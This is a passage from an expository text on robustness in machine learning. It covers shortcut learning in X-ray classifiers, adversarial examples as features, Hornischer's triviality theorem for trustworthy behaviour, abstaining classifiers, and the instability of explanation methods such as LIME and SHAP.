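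The problem affects more than one disease and more than one kind of network, and more data doesn't necessarily solve it, as *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* points out. Better data can solve it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that can recognise only one kind of shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness. If such a network can tell the infected patients in a dataset from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. The researchers found shortcuts of sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The method can rule out only the shortcuts that somebody has thought of.

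### Patterns that people cannot see

Once someone points out the letters on an X-ray, it is easy to see why a network shouldn't use them. Adversarial examples are harder to understand, because the change that turns a correct answer into an error is often invisible. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes often exploit patterns that really do predict the label. Many researchers had thought the errors were statistical accidents caused by noise in the training data or by the huge number of pixels.

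They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, for example how furry an image is. For simplicity, they rescale every feature so that its average is 0 and its variance 1, and they write the label y as 1 or −1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still does so after an adversary has made the worst permitted change δ to each input:

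E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A toy example shows how a feature can meet the upper condition and fail the lower one. Suppose half of a set of photographs show dogs (y = 1) and half show cats (y = −1), and each photograph consists of two numbers. The first, x₁, describes the ears and equals y in 90 per cent of the photographs and −y in the rest. The second, x₂, describes a tint too faint to see and always equals 0.01·y. After rescaling, the features are f₁ = x₁ and f₂ = 100·x₂. The correlation with the label is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the ears and 1 for the tint.

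An adversary who can change each number by up to 0.02 can reduce the figure for the ears to 0.78 and the figure for the tint to 100 × (0.01 − 0.02) = −1, so that the tint indicates the wrong animal every time. A network that relies on the tint then gets every ordinary photograph right and every altered one wrong, while a network that relies on the ears gets 90 per cent right in both cases. Ordinary training still favours the tint because it gives the lower loss.

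To find out whether real photographs contain anything like the tint, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets with seemingly wrong labels. They started with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and an ordinary network trained on it. They altered each photograph slightly so that the network put it in a different class, then changed the label to that class. A person would see, say, an obvious dog labeled "cat". The researchers then trained a new network on only these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. If the alterations were noise, the new network should have learned nothing about real cats.

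They chose each new class at random in one version and by a fixed rule in another, for instance by relabelling every dog as a cat. They did the same with a simplified version of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary photographs from simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
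| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10 per cent accuracy. The figure of 43.7 per cent is the lowest in its column but the strongest evidence, because under the fixed rule the visible content of a training image consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A network that had learned to call dog shapes "cat" would have got ordinary dogs wrong, so the network's correct answers must have come from the invisible patterns. This is less certain with random classes, because the alterations may have made the visible content very slightly informative. Ilyas and colleagues cite a check by Gabriel Goh, who found that this leak could account for a small amount of accuracy.

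In the converse experiment, they took a network that had learned to resist adversarial changes and constructed images that kept the features it used but made other features useless. Ordinary training on those images produced a network with good accuracy and considerable resistance to attack. When they constructed the images from an ordinary network instead, the same training produced good accuracy but almost no resistance. Fragility therefore depends on what the data contain as well as on how the network is trained.

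Their account also explains why an alteration that fools one network often fools others. Networks that learn from the same kind of data tend to pick up the same useful patterns, so a change to those patterns affects them all. Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs of network on the images labelled by the fixed rule. The original adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images.

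They don't claim that every adversarial example works this way. Preetum Nakkiran had constructed some that don't transfer between networks and from which a new network can't learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one set of weights, and distinguishes them from examples that exploit features of the data.

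### The price of resistance

If networks rely on fragile patterns because the patterns help, then a network that has to do without them should be less accurate on ordinary images. In the toy example the price is ten percentage points. The usual way to make a network do without them is adversarial training, in which the program looks for the worst small change to each training image and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed image. (This also alters the explanations that people get from the network, as a later section describes.)

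RobustBench, a public leaderboard, records how accurately image-classifying networks perform on ordinary images and under a standard set of attacks. In its CIFAR-10 ranking, an attacker may change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In April 2026 the top network classified 93.68 per cent of images correctly without an attack and 73.71 per cent under attack. Another network had scored 75.28 per cent under the standard attacks, but a stronger attack reduced its score to 73.10 per cent. Accuracy measured under a given set of attacks is therefore an upper limit, because a stronger attack may lower it.

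Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 defended networks on RobustBench with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, where the permitted change is only 4 steps, the most robust network was 62.12 per cent accurate under attack and 78.80 per cent accurate on ordinary images, while the best ordinary network reached 91.0 per cent. Some of that difference comes from the networks' design rather than the defence. Defended networks were on average 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet than ordinary networks of the same design. On CIFAR-10 the average gap was 7.6 points, although Bunzel had to compare more than half of those networks with ones of a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the same design.

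This is what one would expect from Ilyas and colleagues' account, but it doesn't prove that robustness must reduce accuracy. Bunzel took the accuracies from published sources, and the networks were trained in different ways. The gap has also narrowed over the years. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial problem for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training fails to find it. The newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the ranking may understate what is now possible.

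These figures also don't measure how well a network will perform with a new scanner or a different group of patients. Bunzel warns that robust accuracy may differ under corrupted images or distribution shift. In the case of the X-ray networks, a laterality marker is large and bright, and a change of a few steps per pixel would hardly affect it. It would probably count as a robust feature in Ilyas and colleagues' terms, so adversarial training would do little to stop a network from relying on it.

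### Artefacts and real regularities

Critics of Ilyas and colleagues' result tended to take the patterns for noise, while defenders tended to take them for real regularities in the data. The philosopher Cameron Buckner replied to both, first in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), that some of the patterns may be artefacts, which are systematic, reproducible patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn itself hasn't changed. Every listener on the platform hears the drop, so it isn't noise, but a listener who attributes it to the horn is wrong.

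One of Buckner's examples, from signal processing, is closer to what a network does. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. If the signal jumps suddenly, say from −1 to 1, the sum overshoots next to the jump and peaks at about 1.18. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. The overshoot is useful for locating the jump but misleading about how high the signal goes. Buckner imagines engineers applying the method to a recording of a heart. The overshoot may help them measure the rhythm, but they could make a serious mistake if they trusted it when setting the voltage of a pacemaker.

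Some of the patterns a network relies on could also come from the many transformations it applies to its input. In one case, early networks that generated images left a faint checkerboard in them. Researchers traced it to a particular setting in how the networks enlarged images, and could then predict the checkerboard and reduce it.

Buckner doesn't conclude that the patterns in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment are artefacts. Networks do well at Go, particle physics and protein folding perhaps because these fields are full of complicated patterns that people can't grasp. Similarly, many birds have four types of colour receptor where humans usually have three, and they see real contrasts in each other's feathers that humans miss. The line between what people can and can't see isn't sharp. Buckner cites an experiment in which Zhou and Firestone showed people adversarial images and asked which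 label a computer would give them. The participants chose the network's label far more often than they would have by chance.

An older puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman underlies this problem. He defined "grue" to mean green before some future time and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Goodman asked what entitles scientists to project only the first into the future. W. V. Quine answered that evolution had shaped human senses to pick out features worth tracking. Networks don't share that history, so Quine's answer gives no reason to trust the features they pick out, though it is no reason to reject them either, because he expected mature sciences to stop relying on the inborn sense of similarity.

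Buckner therefore calls for a theory that classifies these patterns and identifies the conditions that produce each kind. Goh had already proposed two kinds. An ensemble combines many weak, fragile features, each useless on its own, into a robust and useful one, and scientists might want to keep it. A containment mixes a good feature with a useless, fragile one, much as "grue" mixes two colours, and researchers could always replace it with the good feature alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* continues this work by separating bugs from features.

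Buckner also recommends triangulation, which means applying many different networks to the same data and giving more credence to features that keep appearing. This is Wimsatt's robustness analysis applied to networks. Agreement among the networks can rule out a blind spot in one set of weights, but not an artefact of something they all have in common, and Buckner admits that researchers don't yet know which settings they would have to vary. The X-ray study suggests that they would also have to vary the source of the data. Its simpler networks failed in the same way as the complex one because they had learned from the same confounded images.

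### Whether relying on such a pattern is an error

Ilyas and colleagues regard adversarial vulnerability as a "human-centric phenomenon". In training an image classifier, a tint that people cannot see is as useful as an animal's ear if it predicts the label, and only people consider it the wrong feature to use. If the tint is a reliable predictor, calling its use a mistake seems to reflect a prejudice in favour of human eyesight.

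The argument is right that a pattern's visibility to humans is a poor criterion for whether a network should rely on it. Anyone can see the letters on an X-ray, and they are still the wrong thing to rely on. A bird that chooses a mate by a colour no human can see isn't making a mistake. But whether the patterns predict labels "reliably" depends on the test. Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on photographs from the same collection as the training images. A network that relied on the letters on X-rays also did well on that kind of test, with an AUC of 0.99, and failed in another country. Good results on CIFAR-10 show that the patterns are useful for classifying images in CIFAR-10. Finding out whether they are useful for recognising cats in general would require testing the networks on photographs that other people took with other cameras.

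A pattern that passes that test too may still be unsuitable for the task, as the example of the patient's sex shows. A network that only learned to recognise men could predict infection better than chance in every hospital where infection is more common in men. But the doctor already knows the patient's sex, so if she treats the network's score as evidence from the lungs, she counts the same fact twice.

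Whether it is safe to rely on a pattern that a tiny change can reverse also depends on the circumstances. It is dangerous where somebody stands to gain by altering the input, however well the pattern usually predicts. An astronomer who searches telescope data for planets has no such opponent and could reasonably accept the same pattern for the sake of accuracy. So relying on a pattern that people can't see is an error only when the pattern fails under the conditions in which people use the model, or when they take it for evidence of something else.

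Buckner's demand for a theory matters most for the conditions that nobody has tested. Anyone who knows that hospitals use different styles of marker can predict where the X-ray networks will fail, before any patient is misdiagnosed. To make similar predictions about networks that rely on the patterns Ilyas and colleagues found in CIFAR-10, researchers would first need to know where those patterns come from.

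## A proof of the limits of robust and trustworthy behaviour

The X-ray networks failed because of their training data, and better data would have helped. Other failures of robustness would remain even with perfect data, because a classifier has to switch from one class to another somewhere, and two images on either side of the switch can be almost identical. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer 2025) develops this observation into a theorem. For every notion of robustness and trustworthiness that satisfies four plausible principles, trustworthy behaviour is trivial, meaning that it never appears or disappears when an input changes slightly.

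### From a 2 to a 7

Hornischer's main example is a model that classifies pictures of handwritten digits. A picture is a list of pixel values, and the distance between two pictures is the square root of the summed squared differences between their pixel values. Two pictures count as similar if this distance is below a fixed number ε, say 0.1. A behaviour is anything an outside observer can report about the model's output, such as "the model classifies this picture as a 2". The model shows a behaviour robustly on a picture if it shows that behaviour both on the picture and on every similar one. Only realistic pictures count, so the model's output on random dots doesn't matter.

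Suppose that a behaviour is trustworthy only if the model shows it robustly wherever it shows it at all. Suppose also that the set of realistic pictures is path-connected, meaning that any realistic picture can be changed continuously into any other, with only realistic pictures along the way.

The artist starts with a clear 2 and gradually shortens the bottom stroke and straightens the curve until the picture is a clear 7. If the path is 10 units long, dividing it into 101 equal steps makes each step just under 0.1. The model classifies the first picture as a 2. If that behaviour is trustworthy, the model also classifies the second picture as a 2, because the two are similar. The same reasoning applies to the second picture and the third, and after 101 steps the model classifies the clear 7 as a 2. So a trustworthy behaviour occurs on all realistic pictures or on none. A model that classifies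 both clear digits correctly must break the rule somewhere on the path by classifying one picture as a 2 and the next as something else.

Without the assumption of a continuous path, the pictures fall into clusters, each linked by chains of similar pictures. A trustworthy behaviour occurs either throughout a cluster or nowhere in it. This is harmless if all the 2s form one cluster and all the 7s another. Hornischer is concerned about tasks whose classes aren't separated this way. For example, pneumonia can be so mild that the patient's X-ray barely differs from a healthy person's.

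Engineers already knew that no useful classifier can be robust at every point, since some inputs always lie arbitrarily close to a boundary between classes. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) treat this as obvious in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. Hornischer adds a more general theorem that doesn't depend on measuring distances.

### Robust outputs and safe beliefs

The walk from 2 to 7 resembles an argument by the philosopher Timothy Williamson about whether people always know their own feelings. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, describes a woman who wakes up freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. Suppose that whenever she feels cold, she knows it. Williamson adds that if she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she must still feel cold a millisecond later, because she can't detect so small a change and her belief would otherwise be too unreliable to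 count as knowledge. Applied one millisecond at a time, these two assumptions imply that she still feels cold at noon. Williamson concludes that she can feel cold without being in a position to know it.

Critics of Williamson mostly attack the step from one millisecond to the next. The corresponding step in Hornischer's argument is harder to attack because it follows from the definition of robustness. A critic can instead question whether trustworthy behaviour has to be robust in this sense.

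Hornischer defends that requirement partly by citing the European Commission's expert group on AI, which lists robustness among the conditions for trustworthy AI, and partly by an analogy with knowledge. Many philosophers hold that knowledge must be safe, meaning that a person who knows something would not have been wrong in similar situations. In Bertrand Russell's example, a man looks at a clock that stopped exactly 24 hours earlier. He gets the time right but doesn't know it, since he would have been wrong had he looked a minute earlier. Hornischer compares this to a network that correctly recognises a stop sign but would fail if the sign had a small sticker on it. The network's output is correct and results from long training, much as a belief can be true and justified, but something is still missing. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, connects trustworthiness to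 knowledge more directly, arguing that an algorithm is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct.

The analogy supports a weaker requirement than Hornischer's. Srinivasan discusses two versions of safety. On the stricter one, a person knows that she feels cold only if she feels cold in all very similar cases. On the other, which Srinivasan finds more plausible, she knows it only if she doesn't falsely believe it in any similar case, though she may stop believing it. Hornischer also states the safety condition in this second form. Applied to the digits, it would require that any similar picture the model classifies as a 2 really is a 2. Hornischer's principle instead requires the model to keep classifying similar pictures as 2s, whatever they show.

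A model that switched at exactly the right picture would meet the safety condition and still violate Hornischer's principle. Srinivasan would probably object to such a model too, since she argues that someone whose belief happened to end at the right moment could easily have held it a moment too long. Similarly, a network trained on the same data in a different order might have switched one picture too late. So the analogy gives a reason for caution near the boundary, but not for giving the same answer on both sides of it.

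### The four principles

Hornischer's general theorem assumes only some basic logic and four principles, and leaves "similar" and "trustworthy" undefined. To state the principles, let φ stand for a behaviour, ¬φ for its absence, → for "if … then" and ∨ for "or". Then □φ means that the model shows φ robustly on a given input, and ◇φ means that it does not robustly lack φ. On the simplest reading, □φ means that every similar input gives φ, and ◇φ means that at least one does. Sφ means that the model shows φ on some input, however different from the given one.

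| Principle | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Factivity | □φ → φ | If the model shows a behaviour robustly, it shows it. |
| Robustness | φ → □φ, for trustworthy φ | If the model shows a trustworthy behaviour, it shows it robustly. |
| Countermodels | ¬φ → S□¬φ, for trustworthy φ | If a trustworthy behaviour is absent on some input, it is robustly absent on some input. |
| Moore-closure | If φ is trustworthy, so is φ ∨ □¬φ | If a behaviour is trustworthy, so is the fact that nobody can easily trick the model into it. |

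Factivity looks safe because every input is similar to itself. Countermodels is meant as a minimal test that a behaviour can clearly fail to occur. It only requires that there be some picture that the model robustly does not classify as a 7, and a clear 2 or a completely black picture should meet this requirement. A picture on the border between a 1 and a 7 would not, because even if the model may not classify it as a 7, it would classify a slightly altered copy as one.

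Moore-closure is named after Moore sentences, which have the form "p is true, but I don't know it". The formula φ ∨ □¬φ is true of a picture if the model classifies it as a 2, or if the model doesn't and no small change to the picture would make it do so. Someone who trusts the model when it classifies a picture as a 2 will presumably also want to trust that it can't easily be tricked into doing so wrongly.

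According to the theorem, if notions of robustness and trustworthiness satisfy all four principles, then every trustworthy behaviour is trivial, meaning that ◇φ and □φ hold on exactly the same inputs. On the simplest reading, if any picture similar to a given picture is classified as a 2, then every picture similar to the given one is too, so there is no boundary between 2s and other digits.

### The proof

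Hornischer's proof adapts Fitch's paradox, which the logician Frederic Fitch published in 1963. The paradox is that if every truth can be known, then every truth is already known. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002), the idea came from an anonymous referee in 1945, whom the philosophers Brogaard and Salerno identified in 2005 as Alonzo Church.

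To see why, suppose that it rained on a certain island in the year 900 and that nobody ever knows this. Then "it rained, and nobody ever knows that it rained" is true. If every truth can be known, somebody could know this one. That person would know that it rained. They would also know that nobody ever knows it rained, and since only truths can be known, nobody would know that it rained. This is a contradiction, so if every truth can be known, there can't be rain that nobody ever knows about.

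In Hornischer's version, "robustly" replaces "known" and "on some input" replaces "possibly". Countermodels then plays the part of the claim that every truth can be known, though only for the absence of trustworthy behaviours. Let φ be "the model classifies the picture as a 2", and assume that φ is trustworthy. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose, for contradiction, that the model doesn't classify picture s as a 2 but does classify some similar picture as a 2. A small change would then trick the model, so φ ∨ □¬φ is false of s. Call this formula ψ.
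2. By Moore-closure, ψ is trustworthy.
3. Since ψ is false of s, Countermodels implies that it is robustly false of some picture t, which may look nothing like s.
4. For ψ to be false of a picture, two things must hold: the model doesn't classify it as a 2, and a small change would trick the model into doing so. Both therefore hold robustly at t.
5. Because the first holds robustly, the model classifies no picture similar to t as a 2.
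6. Because the second holds robustly, Factivity implies that it holds at t itself. So the model does classify some picture similar to t as a 2, which contradicts step 5.

So if the model classifies at least one picture similar to s as a 2, it also classifies s as a 2. By the Robustness principle, it does so robustly, and therefore classifies every picture similar to s as a 2.

### Three readings of robustness

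Hornischer tests the theorem on three definitions of □. One of them, the uniform reading, uses a fixed distance, like the 0.1 in the walk from 2 to 7. If "trustworthy" means "robust", this reading satisfies all four principles, so trustworthy behaviour is trivial. Hornischer concludes that uniform robustness is too strong for all but the simplest tasks.

For uniform robustness, though, most of the proof is unnecessary. Distance is symmetric, so if s is within 0.1 of t, then t is within 0.1 of s. Therefore, if the model classifies a picture similar to s as a 2, applying the Robustness principle to that picture implies that the model also classifies s as a 2. Countermodels and Moore-closure matter only for other readings of robustness.

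On the non-uniform reading, every picture has some safe distance, which may shrink near a boundary. Suppose a network scores each picture on how likely it is to show a stop sign and answers "yes" if the score is above 0.9, and that changing a picture by a small distance changes its score by at most that distance. A picture with a score of 0.95 then has a safe distance of 0.05. At 0.901 the safe distance is only 0.001, but that is still above zero, so the answer "yes" counts as robust for every picture that gets it.

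This reading avoids triviality and gives the same result under all the usual measures of distance between pictures, but it is too weak. Typical networks are continuous functions, meaning that their scores don't jump, so every such classifier has a robust "yes" regardless of its training. Even a network that a small sticker can fool passes the test. Requiring a minimum safe distance, such as one larger than a computer's rounding error, would bring back the uniform reading and its problems. Hornischer suggests looking for a notion of closeness that matches human perception better than pixel distance does.

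The probabilistic reading replaces "all similar inputs" with "most of them". For each state s (an input, or an input together with an output), it assigns probabilities to the other states, usually giving similar states more. The model shows φ robustly at s if the probability of φ, as assigned for s, is greater than a threshold τ. The same definition can cover language models. When asked for an interesting fact about Paris, a model mentions Paris robustly if the total probability of the answers that mention it is greater than τ. A particular answer may still leave Paris out, so a behaviour can be robust at a state without occurring there, and Factivity fails. Hornischer shows that a weaker form of Factivity is enough for the theorem.

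To show that this reading can avoid triviality, Hornischer uses an example with two states, a and b, and a threshold of 2/3. The states are abstract, but one can think of a as a picture that the model classifies as a 2 and of b as a borderline picture that it doesn't.

| Measured from | Probability of a | Probability of b | Robustly a 2? | Robustly not a 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3/4 | 1/4 | yes | no |
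| b | 1/2 | 1/2 | no | no |

The only trustworthy behaviour in the example is "classified as a 2". The Robustness principle holds because the model shows this behaviour only at a, where the behaviour has probability 3/4, which is above 2/3. Moore-closure holds because "robustly not a 2" is false everywhere, so adding it after an "or" changes nothing. The weaker form of Factivity holds because each state gives itself a probability of at least 1/3. But Countermodels fails, because the behaviour is absent at b and no state gives its absence a probability above 2/3. The behaviour is not trivial, since at b the model robustly shows neither it nor its absence.

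Probabilistic robustness has its own drawbacks. Two behaviours can each be robust without being robust together. If a model recognises a sign in 70 per cent of cases and estimates its distance correctly in 70 per cent, it may do both in only 40 per cent. Attackers also don't choose changes at random. If one change in a million fools the model, a random change is very unlikely to cause a failure, but an attacker will use the one that does. Freiesleben and Grote would probably classify probabilistic robustness under uncertainty quantification, which weights scenarios by probability, rather than under robustness.

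### Which principle to give up

Hornischer's paper appeared in December 2025, and no reply seems to have been published yet. Countermodels fails on both of its non-trivial readings. Hornischer takes this as tentative evidence for giving it up, and a closer look at the proof supports that conclusion.

The case for Countermodels is based on ordinary behaviours, such as classifying a picture as a 7, for which a black picture is a convincing countermodel. But the proof applies the principle to ψ, the claim that nobody can trick the model by a small change, which is false only of pictures next to a boundary. For ψ to be robustly false, every picture around some picture would have to be next to the boundary, and none could be on the other side. Steps 4 to 6 prove that this is impossible. So the plausibility of Countermodels for 7s is no reason to expect it to hold for ψ.

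Suppose the example has an extra state c, a clear 7, and the probabilities measured from c are 9/10 for c and 1/10 for b. Countermodels now holds for "classified as a 2", because "not classified as a 2" is robustly true at c. The claim ψ is true at a and c, and robustly so, but false at b. The probability of b is at most 2/3 from every state, so Countermodels still fails for ψ. A designer can therefore keep the principle for the digits and drop it for claims about trickery. Philosophers have considered a similar response to Fitch. Hornischer cites Michael Dummett for the worry that "every truth can be known" should cover only sentences of a certain logical form.

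When the distance is fixed, however, restricting Countermodels doesn't avoid the result, because the Robustness principle alone produces it. Anyone who wants a guarantee of a definite size therefore has to change the Robustness principle.

### Classifiers that may abstain

Leino and colleagues designed a classifier that can decline to answer. They call it globally robust if no two inputs within a distance ε of each other get different answers, where abstaining doesn't count as an answer. For each class i, they calculate a number Kᵢ that limits how fast the network's score for that class can change as the input changes. Suppose class j has the highest score, yⱼ. The score for abstaining is then the largest value, over all other classes i, of

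yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε.

This allows for the worst case, in which the leading class's score falls and a rival's rises as much as possible. Suppose the score for 2 is 5.0, the score for 7 is 3.0, both Ks are 4 and ε is 0.1. Abstaining scores 3.0 + 8 × 0.1 = 3.8, so the classifier answers "2". If the scores for 2 and 7 were instead 4.3 and 3.8, abstaining would score 4.6 and the classifier would abstain. Whenever the classifier does answer, no change smaller than ε could have altered the original network's answer.

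Neither paper considers whether abstention is a way around Hornischer's theorem, so the argument that follows goes beyond both. Abstention doesn't satisfy the Robustness principle as it stands. There is still a last picture on the path that gets the answer "2", or at least pictures as close as one likes to the edge, and a small change to such a picture makes the classifier abstain. But this is a much less serious failure than a switch to 7. If A stands for abstaining, a reasonable replacement for the principle is

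φ → □(φ ∨ A), where φ is a definite answer.

In words, if the classifier answers "2", it answers "2" or abstains on all similar pictures. The path from 2 to 7 is then no longer a problem, because a "2" guarantees only that the next picture gets a "2" or no answer, and nothing follows from an abstention about the next picture. The classifier can answer "2" at the start of the path, abstain in the middle and answer "7" at the end. This condition also fits the more plausible version of the safety condition, which allows a careful person to stop believing something before it stops being true.

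Leino and colleagues hope that the classifier will abstain only on unrealistic inputs. But if realistic pictures form a continuous path from 2 to 7, as Hornischer's special case assumes, the classifier must abstain on some of them. In Leino and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits with ε = 1.58, the network classified 97.0 per cent of pictures correctly, but only 62.8 per cent both correctly and with a guarantee. So it would have abstained on about a third of the pictures although its best guess was right. Some of these abstentions occur because the formula is conservative, and later methods may need fewer.

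Users also have to treat an abstention differently from a negative answer. Suppose a hospital's classifier can answer "pneumonia", answer "healthy" or abstain, and the software alerts a doctor only when the answer is "pneumonia". The doctor then can't tell "healthy" from an abstention, because neither produces an alert. The boundary between an alert and no alert is sharp, and a small change in the input can cross it, so the original problem returns for anyone who relies on the absence of an alert.

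### Explanations of what a model doesn't do

The theorem assumes so little about robustness that □ can be interpreted in other ways. Hornischer suggests reading □φ as "we can explain why the model shows φ on this input". A behaviour is explainable if we can explain it whenever it occurs. The Robustness principle, with "explainable" in place of "trustworthy", then holds by definition. If the theorem's other assumptions also hold, Countermodels must fail. There is then an explainable behaviour that is absent on at least one input, but whose absence we can't explain on any input.

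The theorem is compatible with a bank being able to explain every loan its model approves and most of the loans it refuses. Let φ be "the model approves the loan", and suppose that the bank can explain every approval but not every refusal. The bank can't always explain the absence of the composite behaviour from the proof, "the model approves the loan, or we can explain why it doesn't". This behaviour is absent when the model refuses a loan and nobody can explain the refusal. To explain its absence, the bank would have to explain the refusal and also explain why nobody can explain the refusal, and it can't do both.

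The argument also needs several assumptions about explanation:

- We can explain only what actually happens. Hornischer links this to faithfulness, but it is much weaker. An explanation of a refusal can cite the wrong reason even though the model did refuse the loan.
- If we can explain something, we can also explain why we can explain it. Hornischer's reason is that we can point to the explanation. But if LIME gives a simple formula for one applicant, pointing to the formula shows only that an explanation exists, not why such a simple formula was available for this applicant.
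- An explanation of two behaviours together explains each of them, and logically equivalent descriptions of a behaviour are equally explainable. Hornischer also considers a stricter logic, on which an explanation must contain exactly the relevant information and nothing more. An explanation of two behaviours together might then contain too much to explain either one alone, and it isn't clear that the theorem would survive.
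- Some cases have no explanation. If we could explain every approval and every refusal, the behaviour would be trivial in Hornischer's technical sense, and Countermodels wouldn't have to fail. For robustness, triviality is a problem in tasks where no gap separates the classes, but for explanations it would mean that the bank could answer every applicant who asked for a reason.

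## Experiments on the stability of explanations

Hornischer's argument concerns what anyone could explain in principle. Experimenters have tested whether the explanations that existing methods produce stay stable when the input, the model or the explanation method changes. Most of the well-known experiments date from 2017 to 2022 and use networks that are small by today's standards, but the explanation methods they test are still in use. Later researchers have confirmed some of the findings and corrected others.

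### Small changes to the input

If two loan applicants are almost identical and the model gives them the same score, one would expect almost identical explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a measure of how far this holds. Write e(x) for the explanation of the model's output on input x, as a list with one number per feature. The measure is the largest value of

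‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

over all inputs x′ within a small distance ε of x. The double bars stand for ordinary distance, so the ratio compares how far the explanation moves with how far the input moves. The measure is a local Lipschitz estimate, because mathematicians call a function Lipschitz continuous if this ratio never exceeds some fixed number.

Suppose the bank measures money in thousands of euros and compares the SHAP values of the loan applicant from the opening section with those of two others whose risk also rounds to 0.80:

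| Applicant | Distance from the original | Income | Debts | Change in the explanation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 | – |
| Owes 100 euros more | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.028 | 0.28 |
| Earns 100 euros more | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.198 | 1.98 |

If no other input within 0.1 gives a higher ratio, the estimate for the original applicant is 1.98. In practice, another 100 euros of income would change the main reason for the refusal from income to debts. The estimate depends on the units and would be about 0.002 if distances were measured in euros. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set no universal threshold and use the estimate to compare methods.

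They computed it for LIME and SHAP on random forests (collections of decision trees) trained on standard tabular datasets, and for a wider range of methods on a network that recognises handwritten digits. Minor changes to a digit affected every method's explanations, LIME's most of all. They also altered a photograph of a bull mastiff almost imperceptibly. The network's confidence fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the saliency map looked very different.

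Methods such as LIME, which query the model on altered inputs, were less stable overall than methods that use gradients. The comparison may understate the instability of LIME and SHAP. Instability was measured as the change in the explanation divided by the distance between the inputs. Because LIME and SHAP are slow, the search for the neighbour with the largest ratio was limited to 40 evaluations for them, against 200 for the other methods, so it may have missed larger ratios. However, LIME generates its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations, and dividing such a difference by a very small distance gives a large ratio. Part of LIME's measured instability may therefore be sampling noise, which users can reduce by generating more copies.

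Averaging can make gradient maps more stable too. SmoothGrad adds random noise to an image many times and averages the resulting maps. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that for SmoothGrad, and for a variant of LIME, the ratio can't exceed G/(2σ), where G is the steepest slope of the model's output and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If G is 1, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the limit from 5 to 1. With more noise, however, the map describes a wider neighbourhood of the image rather than the image itself.

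In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) tested three explanation methods on 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network had classified correctly. For each photograph, they searched for a change of at most 8 brightness steps per pixel that altered the explanation as much as possible without altering the predicted class. The first method was a simple gradient map. The second, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients on the way from a reference image (often a black one) to the photograph. The third, DeepLIFT, passes contributions backwards through the layers relative to a reference.

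Even random noise of up to 8 steps disturbed the maps. With each of the three methods, less than 30 per cent of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. Two unrelated maps of an image of about 50,000 pixels would share about 2 per cent of their top 1,000 pixels. The designed changes were far more effective than noise. In a photograph of a trailer truck, Ghorbani and colleagues used such a change to move the bright area of the map from the truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack.

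They had similar success with influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affected an output. They trained a network to tell roses from sunflowers, then altered the test images. On average, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five. For one sunflower, the most influential images changed from sunflowers to roses, although the network still classified the picture correctly and with more confidence than before.

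Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the instability to the network, not to the explanation methods. A gradient map shows how sensitive the network is at one exact input, and the maps before and after the change were both correct. The network's sensitivities had changed, for geometrical reasons that a later section explains. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out that whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer looking for faults wants to see everything that influenced the output, including background noise, but someone who hopes to learn about a disease needs the features that the network uses consistently. Her explanations may therefore have to be even more stable than the model.

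Users who face no attacker may also care more about realistic changes than about the worst case. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of networks for tabular data on altered inputs that resemble real cases. They also merged the results of several explanation methods, and report that this helped them understand a decision and judge how robust its explanation was. For the bank, similar real applicants are the more relevant test, unless somebody gains by manipulating the explanation.

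### A change with no effect on the model

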